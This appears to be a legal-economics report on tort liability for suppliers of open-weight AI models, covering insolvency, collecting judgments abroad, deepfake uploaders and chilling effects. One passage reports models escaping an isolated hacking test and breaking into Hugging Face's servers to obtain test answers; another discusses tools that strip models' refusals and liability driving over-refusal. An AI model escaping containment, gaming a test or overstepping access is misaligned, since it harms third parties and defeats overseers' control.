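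Ramakrishnan also argues that the liability rule affects who has influence within a company. Under negligence, a company's general counsel can tell its leaders that following or exceeding best practice for testing and safeguards gives them some protection from bankruptcy. Under strict liability, the general counsel cannot say this about a disaster that would bankrupt the company even if it had taken those precautions. Ramakrishnan therefore expects lawyers and compliance staff to lose influence to businesspeople and programmers, who may be less sensitive to the risks. He accepts that real defendants may be less rational than his example assumes, but thinks the assumption is most reasonable for sophisticated companies. This argument is plausible for a large developer but has little relevance to the three friends, who have no legal department.

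### A $5 billion firm and a $200 billion disaster

Ramakrishnan also gives figures for a smaller firm, which has $5 billion in assets and a model with a 2% chance of causing $200 billion in damage if the firm does nothing. A basic safety regime costs $10 million and cuts the chance to 1%. An advanced regime costs $50 million and cuts it to 0.5%, and a comprehensive regime costs $200 million and cuts it to 0.1%. He says that negligence gives the firm a significant incentive to adopt the advanced and comprehensive regimes, but he does not show the calculations. This report's calculations below assume that the firm is risk neutral, meaning that it cares only about its average cost, and that victims are certain to sue and win if the firm is liable.

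| Safety regime | Cost of regime | Chance of disaster | Total expected cost to society | Expected cost to the firm under strict liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $4 billion | $100 million |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $2.01 billion | $60 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $1.05 billion | $75 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $400 million | $205 million |

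The comprehensive regime is best for society and would lower the total expected cost to $400 million. Under strict liability, the firm chooses the basic regime because it counts each disaster as a loss of $5 billion instead of $200 billion.

Under negligence, the result depends on what courts require. Suppose first that a firm that meets the standard pays no damages and a firm that falls short is liable for the whole disaster. If courts require the advanced regime, the firm complies, because compliance costs $50 million and its best alternative, the basic regime, would cost $60 million including expected damages. If courts require the comprehensive regime, compliance costs $200 million, so the firm adopts the basic regime, which still costs $60 million, and accepts the risk of bankruptcy.

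A court that applied the usual test correctly would require the comprehensive regime, because moving up to it from the advanced regime costs $150 million and prevents $800 million in expected harm. But the distributor would then choose the basic regime. If the court required only the advanced regime, the distributor would adopt it, which would save society $960 million. *Optimal Negligence Rule under Limited Liability* (Ganuza and Gomez, 2003) proves that this can happen generally. When an injurer cannot pay in full, a court may get more care by requiring less, and the best standard is the highest one that the injurer will choose to meet. In one of the paper's examples, the ideal standard works only if the injurer's assets exceed about 37% of the harm.

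The firm's wealth determines which regime each rule can bring about:

| Safety regime | Assets needed under strict liability | Assets needed under negligence, if courts require this regime |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | $1 billion | $0.5 billion |
| Advanced | $8 billion | $4 billion |
| Comprehensive | $37.5 billion | $30 billion |

For negligence, the calculation divides the money each cheaper regime would save by the chance of disaster under that regime, and uses the largest result. Staying with the advanced regime saves $150 million and leaves a 0.5% chance of disaster, which gives $30 billion. For strict liability, the calculation divides the extra cost of the better regime by the reduction in risk, so the same $150 million divided by 0.4% gives $37.5 billion. If victims had only a 50% chance of proving their case, every amount in the table would double. If their chance was below 15%, neither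 rule would lead even the richest firm to adopt the comprehensive regime.

These figures support part of Ramakrishnan's claim. Negligence does better than strict liability for firms with $4 billion to $8 billion if courts require the advanced regime, and for firms with $30 billion to $37.5 billion if courts require the comprehensive one. His firm is in the first range, but negligence cannot get it to adopt the comprehensive regime.

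Lowering the standard to suit poorer firms would also weaken the incentives of richer ones. A firm with $50 billion would adopt the comprehensive regime under strict liability, but under a negligence rule that required only the advanced regime, it would have no reason to do more. The expected cost to society would then be $650 million higher. Courts could avoid this by setting each firm's standard according to its wealth, but they would need to know what the firm owned when it made its decision, and the firm would have a reason to keep little money in the company that released the model.

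The same reasoning applies to Choi's question of how much care to ask of people who give code away. The hobbyist with $50,000 will never spend more than $50 to avoid liability, so a demanding professional standard and a lenient one will lead to the same behaviour unless the lenient one costs less than $50 to meet.

Ramakrishnan expects a jury to be more forgiving of a firm that did more, rather than to apply an all-or-nothing standard. He argues that when the stakes are this high, even a modest improvement in the odds of escaping liability is a significant incentive. That is true of his first developer. If it had $900 billion, a 1% chance of losing everything would cost it $9 billion on average, so a ten-point improvement in its odds would be worth $900 million. For the $5 billion firm, a modest improvement is not enough. If a jury were certain to find the basic regime careless, the firm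 would choose the advanced regime only if the chance of a jury finding that careless too were 40% or lower. Jurors who have just heard about a $200 billion disaster may not be so forgiving. The firm would not choose the comprehensive regime however juries behave, because it can always adopt the basic regime and expect to lose no more than $60 million.

### Paying only for the harm that carelessness caused

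The analysis so far has assumed that a careless firm is liable for the entire disaster. But victims must prove causation, and some disasters would have happened even if the firm had been careful. In *Insolvency and Biased Standards*, Stremitzer and Tabbach (2009) found that when injurers cannot pay, this requirement can remove the advantage of a negligence rule altogether.

Suppose that courts require the advanced regime and the $5 billion firm adopts only the basic one. Its chance of causing a disaster is 1% instead of 0.5%, so half of the disasters would have happened anyway. If courts could tell which half, the firm would pay only for the disasters its carelessness caused. Its expected damages would fall to $25 million, and the basic regime costs $10 million, for a total of $35 million. Complying would cost $50 million, so the firm would stay with the basic regime, as it does under strict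 liability. Stremitzer and Tabbach proved that when courts can identify the cause and set the standard correctly, negligence and strict liability always produce the same amount of care.

Usually nobody can tell whether better safeguards would have prevented a particular disaster. Courts may then ask whether the carelessness more likely than not caused it. In this example the probability is exactly 50%, so the victims lose and the basic regime costs the firm only $10 million. Under this test, a supplier never has to pay damages for skipping a precaution that would have removed half the risk or less. When the supplier paid for all the harm, negligence had its greatest advantage over strict liability for these weak precautions.

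Stremitzer and Tabbach recommend a third approach, proportional liability, in which courts award a share of the damage equal to the probability that the carelessness caused it. Here the award would be $100 billion, half of the $200 billion in damage. That is still far more than the firm owns, so the firm would lose everything in a disaster and choose the advanced regime, just as it does when liable for the whole amount. Stremitzer and Tabbach also found that proportional liability does better than full liability when courts set the standard too high, as hindsight may lead them to do. Market-share liability in the DES litigation rests on a related idea.

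Courts are less strict in practice than the doctrine suggests. According to Stremitzer and Tabbach, they often award full damages when carelessness clearly raised the risk and nobody can rule it out as the cause of the harm. One of their examples is *Zuchowicz*, and Ramakrishnan's argument about insolvency depends on decisions like it. If courts insisted on strict proof that better safeguards would have prevented the disaster, the $5 billion firm would return to the basic regime. His trillion-dollar example is less vulnerable, because the looser release would cause an extra $4 trillion in damage, still more than everything the developer owns.

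Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan reached similar conclusions about victims who never manage to sue. A negligence rule can partly make up for a low chance of being sued if a careless injurer is liable for the whole harm, but it does no better than strict liability if the injurer pays only for the harm its carelessness caused. They also found that a negligence rule with this limit can lead to less care than strict liability when care costs money. MacMinn likewise found in *On the Judgment Proof Problem* (2002) that strict liability can produce more care in such cases.

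### When limited assets encourage care

In Shavell's model, care takes effort but does not reduce the money available to pay victims. Testing an AI model does reduce it, because a court cannot collect money the supplier has already spent. Beard (1990) showed in *Bankruptcy and Care Choice* that when care uses up an injurer's money, Shavell's prediction under strict liability can reverse, so an injurer who might go bankrupt may take too much care as well as too little.

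Miceli and Segerson explain how limited assets act as a subsidy for care. If there is a 30% chance that an accident will take everything the supplier has, then each dollar it spends on care has a 30% chance of being a dollar it would have lost anyway, so the expected cost of that dollar is 70 cents. In general, the expected cost is one dollar times the probability that no accident happens. The supplier may take excessive care when its assets are close to the size of the harm, because it then has almost as much reason as a solvent supplier to avoid an accident and pays less to do so.

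For rare disasters the subsidy is tiny. If the hobbyist spends $500 on testing, the total cost under strict liability, including expected damages, would be $524.75 instead of $525. For the $5 billion firm, the comprehensive regime would cost $204.8 million instead of $205 million, and the basic regime would still be the cheapest. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, noted that the effect matters less as the probability of harm falls, and Trout adds that for this reason it would not help with catastrophic risks. The subsidy also applies only to care that makes an accident less likely, so it would not help Ramakrishnan's trillion-dollar developer, whose precaution limits the damage instead.

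The subsidy could be large where injury is nearly certain, as it might be for an image model fine-tuned to undress people in photographs. But a supplier that expects to lose everything can just as cheaply pay its owners or buy more advertising, neither of which would make anyone safer.

A more important qualification for companies is that the owners of a bankrupt firm lose its future profits as well as its present assets. Trout describes a model by the economists Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric in which this gives firms another reason to take care, sometimes more care than is efficient. Strict liability would lead the $5 billion firm to choose the comprehensive regime if bankruptcy would also cost its owners $32.5 billion in expected future profits, putting $37.5 billion at stake in total. This is plausible for a fast-growing AI company, whose value may lie mostly in the profits investors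 expect.

The same model gives the opposite result for a firm more likely to fail from poor business than from an accident. Every dollar it spends on safety brings that failure closer, so it takes even less care than Shavell's analysis predicts. Trout cites studies in which firms in financial difficulty had less safe products or more workplace injuries, though he notes that other effects of tight budgets could explain these findings. A start-up running out of money may therefore be a worse risk than its balance sheet suggests. The hobbyist and the three friends give their models away, so they have no future profits from them to protect.

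## Which suppliers could be made to pay

A supplier can be rich and still pay a victim nothing, which the calculations so far have not accounted for because they treat a supplier's assets as one known sum. A judgment usually goes unpaid for one of four reasons.

- The supplier has too few assets, like the three friends in the clinic case.
- The assets are beyond the court's reach. An American court can order a bank in New York to hand over a defendant's deposits, but for money in Beijing the victim has to persuade a Chinese court.
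- Nobody can identify the supplier. An uploader with a pseudonym and a throwaway email address may own a house, but the victim doesn't know whose house it is.
- The supplier keeps its assets in another company. One company releases the model and owns almost nothing, while a parent or sister company holds the money. Courts generally respect this separation unless the owners abused it, for instance by using the company's bank account as their own.

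Anonymity lowers the chance that the supplier pays anything. Being poor, keeping money abroad and keeping it in a sister company all limit how much a victim can collect. Suppose a laboratory has $2 billion in China and American customers owe it $200,000. If it faced the hobbyist's choice about the $500 test, it would also skip the test, which is worth the money only to someone with at least $500,000 to lose. A court could change the laboratory's decision by finding a way to reach the $2 billion, but the hobbyist has no other money to reach.

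### Listed companies and venture-funded laboratories

Trout asked which AI developers could absorb an unexpected liability of $20 billion. That is roughly the most cover he thinks insurers could sell to one company, since the largest single policies, for airlines and nuclear operators, are in the low billions and a few companies hold several. It is not an estimate of the damage AI might do. His figures date from mid-2025.

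| Company | Yearly sales (some extrapolated from recent months) | Valuation | Could it pay $20 billion? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft | hundreds of billions each | low trillions each | Yes |
| OpenAI | $3.7 billion | $300 billion | Unclear |
| xAI | $100 million | $80 billion | Probably |
| Anthropic | $2 billion | $60 billion | Only if investors put in more |
| Scale AI | $900 million | $13 billion | Probably not |
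| Mistral | $30 million | $6 billion | Probably not |
| Cohere | $100 million | – | Probably not |
| Imbue | under $10 million | $1 billion | Probably not |

A company with a high valuation may still be unable to pay a judgment. Most of a start-up's worth lies in its software, its know-how and its staff, who can leave for a competitor because California does not enforce non-compete clauses. Creditors would recover little of that in a bankruptcy. OpenAI could perhaps raise the money from investors, but Trout thinks they might instead rush to sell and force it into bankruptcy. He rated xAI's ability to pay higher because it controlled a very large data centre and had the backing of Elon Musk, the world's richest man.

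Two of these answers are out of date. Since mid-2025 Anthropic has raised very large sums from private investors at much higher valuations, so it would probably pass the test now, though this hardly matters for open weights because it keeps its models closed. xAI has been part of SpaceX since February 2026, according to International Business Times UK. How much that helps a victim depends on whether SpaceX is liable for xAI's debts.

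For victims of open-weight models, it matters more who developed the original model. 10a Labs traced the ancestry of altered models on Hugging Face whose makers had removed the original safeguards. About 57% came from Western base models and 38% from Chinese ones. Of the altered models with an identifiable Western base, 52% came from Meta's models, 17% from Google's and 15% from Mistral's, while 80% of those with a Chinese base came from Alibaba's. If those shares hold generally, about four in ten of these altered models descend from Meta's or Google's weights, three in ten from Alibaba's, and fewer than one in ten from Mistral's. The patient in the clinic case could often trace the model back to a wealthy company, but the original developer also has the strongest defenses of any defendant on breach and causation.

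A listed company could publish its models through a subsidiary with few assets. That would give the parent only limited protection, because a parent is liable for its own carelessness. If the parent's engineers trained the model and its executives approved the release, a victim can sue the parent directly.

Trout now thinks the race for market share distorts safety decisions at the leading developers more than a lack of assets does, because preventing rare catastrophes wins a company few customers. This conclusion surprised him, since his earlier work, like Weil's, had treated the lack of assets as the main problem. His gut feeling is that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Musk would not behave much differently if their companies had to hold $20 billion in cash.

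That is an intuition, but a reasonable one about founders who believe they are deciding the future of humanity. Whether a company passes the solvency test depends heavily on the size of the judgment. All the companies in the table could probably pay the patient's $4 million. The $200 billion disaster in Ramakrishnan's example would bankrupt nearly all the start-ups and strain even the four giants. Trout's survey covers frontier companies, so it leaves out the people who post altered models.

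### Chinese laboratories and judgments abroad

Chinese laboratories publish many of the strongest open-weight models, and an American victim's chance of collecting from them depends mostly on the assets they hold outside China. Alibaba has shares listed in New York and sells cloud computing in the United States, so it has business there to protect. Moonshot is a younger private company in Beijing.

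Collecting inside China is possible but uncertain. China has no treaty with the United States on civil judgments, but its courts can enforce a foreign judgment if the other country's courts would enforce a Chinese one. A court in Wuhan did this for a California judgment in 2017, and 2022 guidance from the Supreme People's Court made this reciprocity easier to establish. The guidance also lets judges refuse any part of an award that far exceeds the actual loss, which would rule out most punitive damages. China does have treaties on civil judgments with some EU members, including France, Italy and Spain, so a French victim is better placed than an American one. Collecting from a European supplier is simpler. A judgment from one EU member state takes effect in the others, so a German victim could pursue Mistral's accounts in France.

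Chinese courts will also not enforce a default judgment, one entered against a defendant who fails to appear, unless the victim properly notified the defendant of the lawsuit. Under the Hague Service Convention, plaintiffs normally send the papers through a Chinese government authority. YMF Law Tokyo's *When Knockoffs Arrive Overnight But Justice Takes Years* (2026) describes how the toy maker Spin Master needed more than two and a half years to win even a preliminary order against sellers of copied toy cars, most of whom were in China. The main obstacle was notifying the defendants. American courts disagree about whether a plaintiff may use a faster route.

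Trademark owners in Chicago's federal court sue dozens of online sellers at once, notify them by email, win by default and collect from the sellers' accounts with American platforms. Technology & Marketing Law Blog's *Seventh Circuit Limits Email Service to Chinese SAD Scheme Defendants* (2026) describes how the hat brand Kangol did this to 25 merchants. One of them, Hangzhou Silk, began to negotiate but did not appear in court, and Kangol took its damages from the merchant's Amazon account. When Hangzhou Silk challenged the judgment, the federal appeals court ruled that plaintiffs cannot serve defendants by email where the Hague Service Convention applies. The Convention covers only defendants with a known address, so the court sent the case back to determine whether Hangzhou Silk's address was known. In September 2026 a seller from Ningbo filed a class action to void thousands of similar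 judgments, according to Cross-Border Counselor LLP's *Chinese E-Commerce Sellers File Class Action* (2026).

Kangol got its money because Amazon, an American company, was holding it. A laboratory that only gives away weights has no money held this way. Moonshot's licence might provide another source of money, because it requires large resellers to sign a separate agreement with the company. If an American reseller owed Moonshot fees under that agreement, a court could order the reseller to pay the victim instead.

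The litigation over Chinese drywall shows that barring a foreign manufacturer from a market can lead it to pay. In the 2000s American builders used imported drywall that gave off sulphur gases and corroded the wiring in people's homes. One manufacturer, Taishan Gypsum, at first ignored the suits, and a federal judge in New Orleans entered a default judgment of about $2.6 million for seven Virginia families. When Taishan did not pay, the judge held it in contempt in 2014 and barred it and its affiliates from doing business in the United States until it took part in the case. Taishan paid the following year, and in 2019 it agreed to a $248 million settlement with other homeowners. But the judge dismissed the claims against the state-owned company at the top of the group because it shared the Chinese government's immunity from suit.

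Missouri has had less success against China itself. In March 2025 a federal judge awarded the state about $24 billion by default on its claim that China had hoarded protective equipment during the pandemic. By the end of 2025 Missouri had collected nothing. Most property of a foreign state is immune from seizure in the United States, but a private laboratory would not have that protection. Taishan is a closer comparison for a laboratory that wants American customers, though a laboratory that only publishes files has no American business that a judge could threaten to stop.

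### Research institutes and people who post altered models

Non-profit institutes are easy to identify, but they tend to spend their grants on salaries and computing, and their donors are not liable for their debts. *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (Gorwa and Veale, 2024) describes a 2022 case involving GPT-J, a language model from EleutherAI, which was then a volunteer research group and is now a non-profit. Yannic Kilcher, a Swiss researcher, fine-tuned GPT-J on more than 130 million posts from a section of the web forum 4chan, used the new model to post over 30,000 messages there, and uploaded it to Hugging Face. Hugging Face had no content policy that covered the model, and its staff eventually blocked access. Anyone injured by the model would have had to choose between suing a group of volunteers, an individual in another country and a start-up.

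Kilcher used his own name, but many uploaders don't. Research on sexual deepfakes gives the best indication of how many there are. In *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) collected the records of every model that its creator had tagged "Celebrity" on Civitai, a popular site for image models. By the end of 2024 there were 34,439, with about 14.9 million downloads. The tag almost always meant that the model produced realistic pictures of a real person, though not always a famous one. One had fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

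The models came from 2,804 accounts. One account posted 975 of them, but 1,397 accounts, almost half, posted only one. Users can tip creators in the site's currency, and the tips for all these models added up to roughly $1,500, or about 50 cents per uploader, which is far too little to pay damages.

Hawkins and colleagues studied 15,349 models from Civitai and Hugging Face that used two popular families of image generators. They labelled the models by hand from their names and descriptions. About 2,080 were deepfake models, of which 96% depicted women. Civitai hosted nine in ten. None of the model descriptions they examined on Hugging Face mentioned the subject's consent. Creators reported needing as few as 20 pictures of a person, and one tutorial advertised a training time of 15 minutes on a good consumer graphics card. The model counts probably understate the problem because they leave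 out privately shared models. They also predate May 2025, when Civitai banned content depicting real people, according to a 404 Media report cited in *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026).

Civitai users also paid each other to make models and images. Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer (2026), in *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes*, gathered 4,847 public requests that offered rewards during the system's first 14 months. They used a language model to sort the requests by subject, then checked the apparent deepfakes by hand and confirmed 323 that asked for a real, identifiable person. Some of these asked for explicit images, which the site prohibited. Users can buy the site's currency with real money, so there may be payment records that would help a victim identify the buyer.

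Language models without safeguards are also common. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) identifies 11,598 among more than 700,000 language models on Hugging Face, which had flagged only 16.5% of them as breaching its content policy. 10a Labs searched by keyword for models published between January 2024 and March 2026, used another model to classify the results, and found 3,471 originals and 8,164 compressed copies that run on ordinary computers. Three accounts made 52% of the copies. One describes itself as a team, one belongs to a student in Cyprus whose huge collection includes a small share of such models, and the third has since disappeared from the site. A victim might struggle to collect from any of these three.

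Some of these suppliers, however, are ordinary businesses. Venice.ai, which sells access to many models, commissioned a version of a Mistral model with its refusals removed, and it offers several such models at published prices. A plaintiff would therefore have an identifiable company to sue and revenue from which to seek payment.

### Tool makers and hosts

The fine-tuning tools that raise the most concern can come from people with little money. In late 2025 one developer released a free program that automates the removal of a model's refusals. People published about 89 new models with refusals removed per month in the 22 months before its release, and about 338 per month in the four and a half months after. The number of known producers grew by about two-thirds, according to 10a Labs. More than half of the new models in early 2026 were made with the program. One developer could hardly pay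 for the harm that hundreds of other people's models might do. Hugging Face could pay more, and it also maintains a free fine-tuning library, but a court is unlikely to find such a general tool defective.

Hosts vary more in wealth. GitHub, where many developers publish tools and applications, belongs to Microsoft, which could pay almost any judgment. Hugging Face is a venture-funded start-up in New York. Civitai had about 3 million registered users in November 2024 but had raised only a little over $5 million from investors, so one judgment as large as the patient's could use up most of that money. American courts can reach all three.

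If the large hosts remove a model, it may move to a host that is harder to reach. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026) examines 4,216 working links to models that people shared on 4chan. Creators had first published 99.6% of these models on Hugging Face or Civitai. The original site had deleted 63% of the models at least once, but people could still download them through other links.

*Judge Won't Let 'DMCA-Ignored' Host Use Cox Ruling to Escape $42m Judgment*, by Van der Sar, gives an example of a judgment against a host abroad. In November 2025, the American broadcaster DISH won a $41.85 million default judgment against Virtual Systems, a Ukrainian hosting company, and its owner. DISH said the company had ignored more than 500 notices about pirated television. A judge has since refused to cancel the judgment, but the company was still trading and telling customers on its website that Ukraine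 is "much more tolerant to copyright breaches".

### What "nudify" services have paid

Nudify services, which turn an ordinary photograph of a person into a fake nude, are closely related to the deepfake models and provide some of the few real examples of collecting money in this field. According to the San Francisco City Attorney's *City Attorney shuts down 10 websites that create nonconsensual deepfake pornography* (2025), their makers took free open-source image models and trained them further on pornography and abuse images. In August 2024, the city sued the owners of the 16 most visited sites under laws on deepfake pornography, child pornography and unfair competition.

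Its lawyers took until March 2025 to identify several of the owners. Some were companies, including two with the Estonian suffix OÜ, and others were individuals. Briver LLC, which had run two of the sites, was the first to settle. It agreed to a permanent ban on operating such services and to pay $100,000 in civil penalties. Together the sites had drawn hundreds of millions of visits in a year.

City Attorney David Chiu told Mantzarlis (2026), in *San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 22 AI nudifiers*, that as of February 2026 the city had served eight defendants and was still trying to serve one more man. Two defendants, Briver and Richard Tang, had settled, and Chiu expected default judgments against at least three companies. Eleven of the sites had gone offline, at least in California. Stanford researcher Riana Pfefferkorn had predicted to Fortune (2024) that the foreign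 owners would be hard to bring to justice, but that a default judgment could lead to orders against the companies that provide their domain names, hosting and payments.

Itai Tech, one of the three companies facing default, was registered in Britain and paid fines there. The UK communications regulator, Ofcom, fined it £50,000 for failing to check users' ages and £5,000 for ignoring a request for information. Itai Tech blocked British users and paid in full, according to Ofcom's *Investigation whether Itai Tech Ltd has failed to comply* (2025). So it had at least enough money to pay a regulator in the country where it was registered. It had also applied to be removed from the company register, as BBC News' *Deepfake 'nudify' site fined £55,000 over lack of age checks* reported, which will make later claims harder. The fines went to public authorities, not to the women in the pictures.

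Private victims have had more trouble. Indicator reported that until recently they mostly sued the people who made and shared the images, and Chiu says it is almost impossible to work out which site produced a given picture. A New Jersey teenager who does know, because a classmate allegedly used the app ClothOff, has sued the app's owner. New Jersey 101.5's *NJ lawsuit highlights risks for minors of AI-generated Images* describes a company registered in the British Virgin Islands and two developers who apparently live in Belarus. Even if she wins damages, she will probably have to try to collect them abroad.

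In Arizona, three women who say a business used their photographs to make sexual images have a better chance of finding it because the main defendants live in the state. According to KGUN 9's *Lawsuit*, the women are also suing the supplier of the AI models and a payment company that allegedly took on the business after mainstream processors had refused.

Nobody seems to have measured what share of court awards victims collect in AI cases, and there are still too few judgments for an average to mean much. Victims of open-weight models could probably expect to collect less than victims in the nudify cases, because nudify services charge their users and so have income, payment accounts and web addresses that an investigator can trace. Someone who uploads model weights for free may leave only a username.

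## Whether liability would stop useful releases or move them elsewhere

The suppliers that could pay a judgment are mostly large companies, which also publish many of the base models that other people alter. If the threat of damages led Google or Amazon to stop publishing weights, researchers and small businesses would lose models they now get for free. Lawyers call this a chilling effect. Criminals might carry on using weights from suppliers that cannot be made to pay, which would leave victims like the patient in the clinic case no safer and with no one to sue.

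### Releases that benefit people who pay nothing

Most people who download a free model pay the supplier nothing, so most of what they gain is an externalised benefit, one that the supplier doesn't receive. A supplier that is liable for all of the harm but receives only a little of the benefit will therefore hold back some models that would have done more good than harm.

Suppose a university laboratory has built a model that translates medical notes. Publishing it is worth $100,000 to the laboratory in reputation and grants, and $5 million to the clinics that would use it for free. The laboratory has tested the model properly, but there is still a 10% chance that it will contribute to a $4 million injury. The expected harm is $400,000, so publication would leave society $4.7 million better off. If the laboratory could pay in full, strict liability would expose it to $400,000 in expected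 damages for a gain of $100,000, and it would not release the model. Under negligence, it would owe nothing because it took reasonable care, so it would publish.

The argument applies only to a supplier that expects to pay damages. If a court could collect only $500,000 from the laboratory, the laboratory's expected damages would be $50,000 and it would publish under either rule. Its lack of money leads to the right decision here, but only by luck, since it would also publish if the model were useless to everyone else. The argument is also weaker for a company like Amazon, which recovers some of the benefit of a free model by selling computing time.

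### Ramakrishnan's case and the replies to it

One of Ramakrishnan's main reasons for preferring negligence is that strict liability makes people bear all the costs of an activity even when they can't keep all of its benefits. He argues that a general-purpose technology is especially likely to benefit people who don't pay for it. He imagines a model that teaches coding so well that a novice uses the lessons to rob someone's cryptocurrency wallet. In another example, a university carelessly fine-tunes a copy of a developer's weights to diagnose rare diseases, and a patient gets the wrong diagnosis. Ramakrishnan doubts that any court would hold the developer liable in the second case unless the developer had reason to expect the university to be careless. He adds that a developer can hardly insure against every use and alteration of a general-purpose model. California's Supreme Court gave a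 similar reason in 2012 for refusing to hold a maker of non-defective parts liable for dangers in other companies' products.

The traditional answer, stated by an English judge in 1880, is that the owner of a dangerous machine should stop using it if the profit will not cover the damage it does. Ramakrishnan replies that markets do not work so neatly, and that some vaccine makers probably left the market because they could not cope with their liability. According to Econlib, an economics website, ten of the thirteen companies that made vaccines for five serious childhood diseases left because of rising liability costs. Vaccines are a good comparison because they also protect people who never buy them. Econlib attributes much of the price of vaccines to liability. The companies that stayed could raise their prices to cover it, but a supplier that gives its model away cannot.

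Fear of liability can also change what a model will do, even if the developer still releases it. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a question about the safe dose of a common medicine. A developer that must pay whenever someone uses the answer for self-harm will train the model to refuse too often. FIRE's *How does the First Amendment govern liability for AI?* predicts the same. It cites the case of two people who needed liver transplants after eating mushrooms that an encyclopedia had wrongly called safe. A federal appeals court rejected their claims against the publisher, partly because the threat of liability would discourage people from writing about anything that might lead to injury. The effect would be smaller for open-weight models where users can train the refusals out, though knowledge that the developer left out of the training data is hard to restore.

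Weil (2025) argues in *The Case for AI Liability* that people exaggerate the danger of liability deterring AI development, because if AI is as promising as its supporters believe, companies will still have strong reasons to invest after paying for the harm they cause. This is a good argument about the industry as a whole, but it applies less well to free releases. Companies invest mostly for future sales, which a company worried about damages could still make by selling access to a closed model. Strict liability for rich developers would therefore probably lead to about as much AI but fewer open-weight releases.

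Weil's other answer is to pay for the benefits separately. *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil 2024) recommends grants, tax credits and prizes for kinds of AI development that benefit the public, and Shavell also favours combining strict liability with subsidies. Ramakrishnan objects that a developer with a generous general subsidy would still have the same reason to make its model refuse the question about doses. Only a payment for the ability to answer it would help, and he does not expect a legislature to design such payments soon. His objection is strongest for chatbots that a company runs itself. With open weights, the most important decision is whether to publish at all, and a payment on publication could influence that. But an official would have to value a model that has no price, and download counts are a poor guide to its benefits.

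Other proposals confine strict liability to certain harms. A model bill published in July by the Future of Life Institute (2026), a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, would apply it to developers of the most advanced AI models when those models cause catastrophic harm. Ramakrishnan accepts that designing new pathogens is an abnormally dangerous ability but sees no clear line between attacking a power grid and finding flaws in ordinary code. He also argues that once many models can do such things, publishing another one may help defenders more than attackers, and that strict liability would ignore this benefit.

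Logue's *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI* would hold manufacturers and businesses that use AI liable regardless of fault, but only for physical injury. One condition is that the AI enterprise be the "cheapest deterrable cost avoider", roughly the party that can prevent the harm at the lowest cost among those whom liability can influence. The three friends could easily have prevented the attack, but they would fail this condition because they had so little to lose.

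### The decision to release at all

Weil's main argument for strict liability concerns activity levels, meaning how much of a risky activity people do rather than how carefully they do it. He notes that when a driver hits a pedestrian, courts ask whether the driver was drunk, texting or speeding, not whether the trip was worth the risk or whether a lighter car would have been safer for other people. He expects courts in AI cases to ask whether a company used established safety techniques, not whether it should have built such a model at all. In a July 2026 manuscript that Ramakrishnan quotes, Weil says "negligence doctrine has no purchase" on harm from behaviour that current science cannot predict or prevent, because no court could name a precaution the company should have taken. Strict liability avoids this problem because the company pays for the harm even if no precaution was available.

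In *Who should be responsible for OpenAI's hack of Hugging Face?*, Weil discusses a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's models escaped from an isolated test of their hacking ability and broke into Hugging Face's servers to get the test answers. OpenAI identified itself, could afford to pay, and published an account of its decision to weaken the models' safeguards for the test. Even so, Weil thinks it would be hard to prove that the company was careless, because testing a less restricted model has benefits.

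Ramakrishnan argues that the decision to release a model can itself be careless. Pennsylvania's Supreme Court held in 2014 that a drug company breaches its duty if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. In a 1951 English case about a woman hit in the street by a cricket ball, one judge said that people should not play cricket where they cannot do so without substantial risk to others. Judges don't let juries decide whether a car journey was worth its risks, because society accepts the ordinary risks of driving. Ramakrishnan sees no such acceptance of dangerous AI releases. He found no case in which an AI developer had defended itself by arguing that a model's dangerous behaviour was impossible to predict or prevent. Developers instead say they took reasonable precautions, as OpenAI argued when the parents of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide,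 sued over ChatGPT.

This answer is convincing when the model itself misbehaves, as when a chatbot urges a child to commit suicide. It is less convincing when a criminal misuses an open-weight model that has many lawful users, because such a model is not too harmful for anyone to use. Ramakrishnan's two arguments also conflict here. To protect externalised benefits, he suggests that judges could dismiss many negligence claims early by ruling that the developer owed no duty. The more often judges did this, the less often a jury would consider whether the release was worth its risks, and the stronger Weil's objection would become.

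Suppose that clinics would gain only $200,000 from the laboratory's model, so that the total benefit is $300,000 against $400,000 in expected harm. The laboratory should then not publish. Strict liability would stop it if it could pay in full, but negligence would not unless a jury found the release itself careless. If courts could collect only $500,000 from the laboratory, it would publish under either rule, because even if every injury led to a judgment, it would pay $50,000 on average. Weil's argument therefore applies only to suppliers with enough money at risk, the same suppliers whose useful releases Ramakrishnan wants to protect. Whether Weil or Ramakrishnan has the better case depends on whether rich developers publish more models that do net harm or more models that do net good but earn them little. Nobody has measured this, and any estimate would have to put a value on free models.

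### Equal treatment and missing records

In *Unbundling AI Openness*, Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma set out a principle of equitable treatment, under which developers of open models should face no heavier burden than developers of closed ones. This would rule out a law that made publishing weights a ground for strict liability while holding closed developers liable only for negligence. The principle is close to Atkinson's position that the same standards should apply to open and closed developers.

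Applying the same rule to open and closed models does not produce the same expected cost. An open model may cause more harm for the same amount of care, because its developer cannot recall it, and its victims are less likely to win without records of use. It is hard to identify a model without the developer's help. After the attack on Hugging Face, the company's investigators reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events but learned which model was behind them only when OpenAI came forward five days later. If someone had run an open-weight model on rented computers, no developer would have had any records to check.

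The perverse incentive that Ramakrishnan identified can be large. Suppose a wealthy company can either run a model on its own servers, with a 1% chance of causing a $100 million loss, or publish the weights, with a 2% chance. Victims could prove their case 80% of the time against the closed model but only 10% of the time against the open one. Under strict liability, the company would expect to pay $800,000 for the closed model and $200,000 for the open one, so it would save $600,000 by publishing the weights, even though this doubles the chance of the loss. The saving would disappear only if victims of the open model won at least 40% of the time.

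As Ramakrishnan argues, negligence liability reverses the incentive if courts treat the open release as careless and the closed one as reasonable. The company then expects to pay $200,000 for the open release and nothing for the closed one. But the open release adds $1 million to the expected harm, so the incentive to choose the safer release is only a fifth as strong as it should be. The company would still choose the open release if it were worth $300,000 more to the company and nothing more to anyone else.

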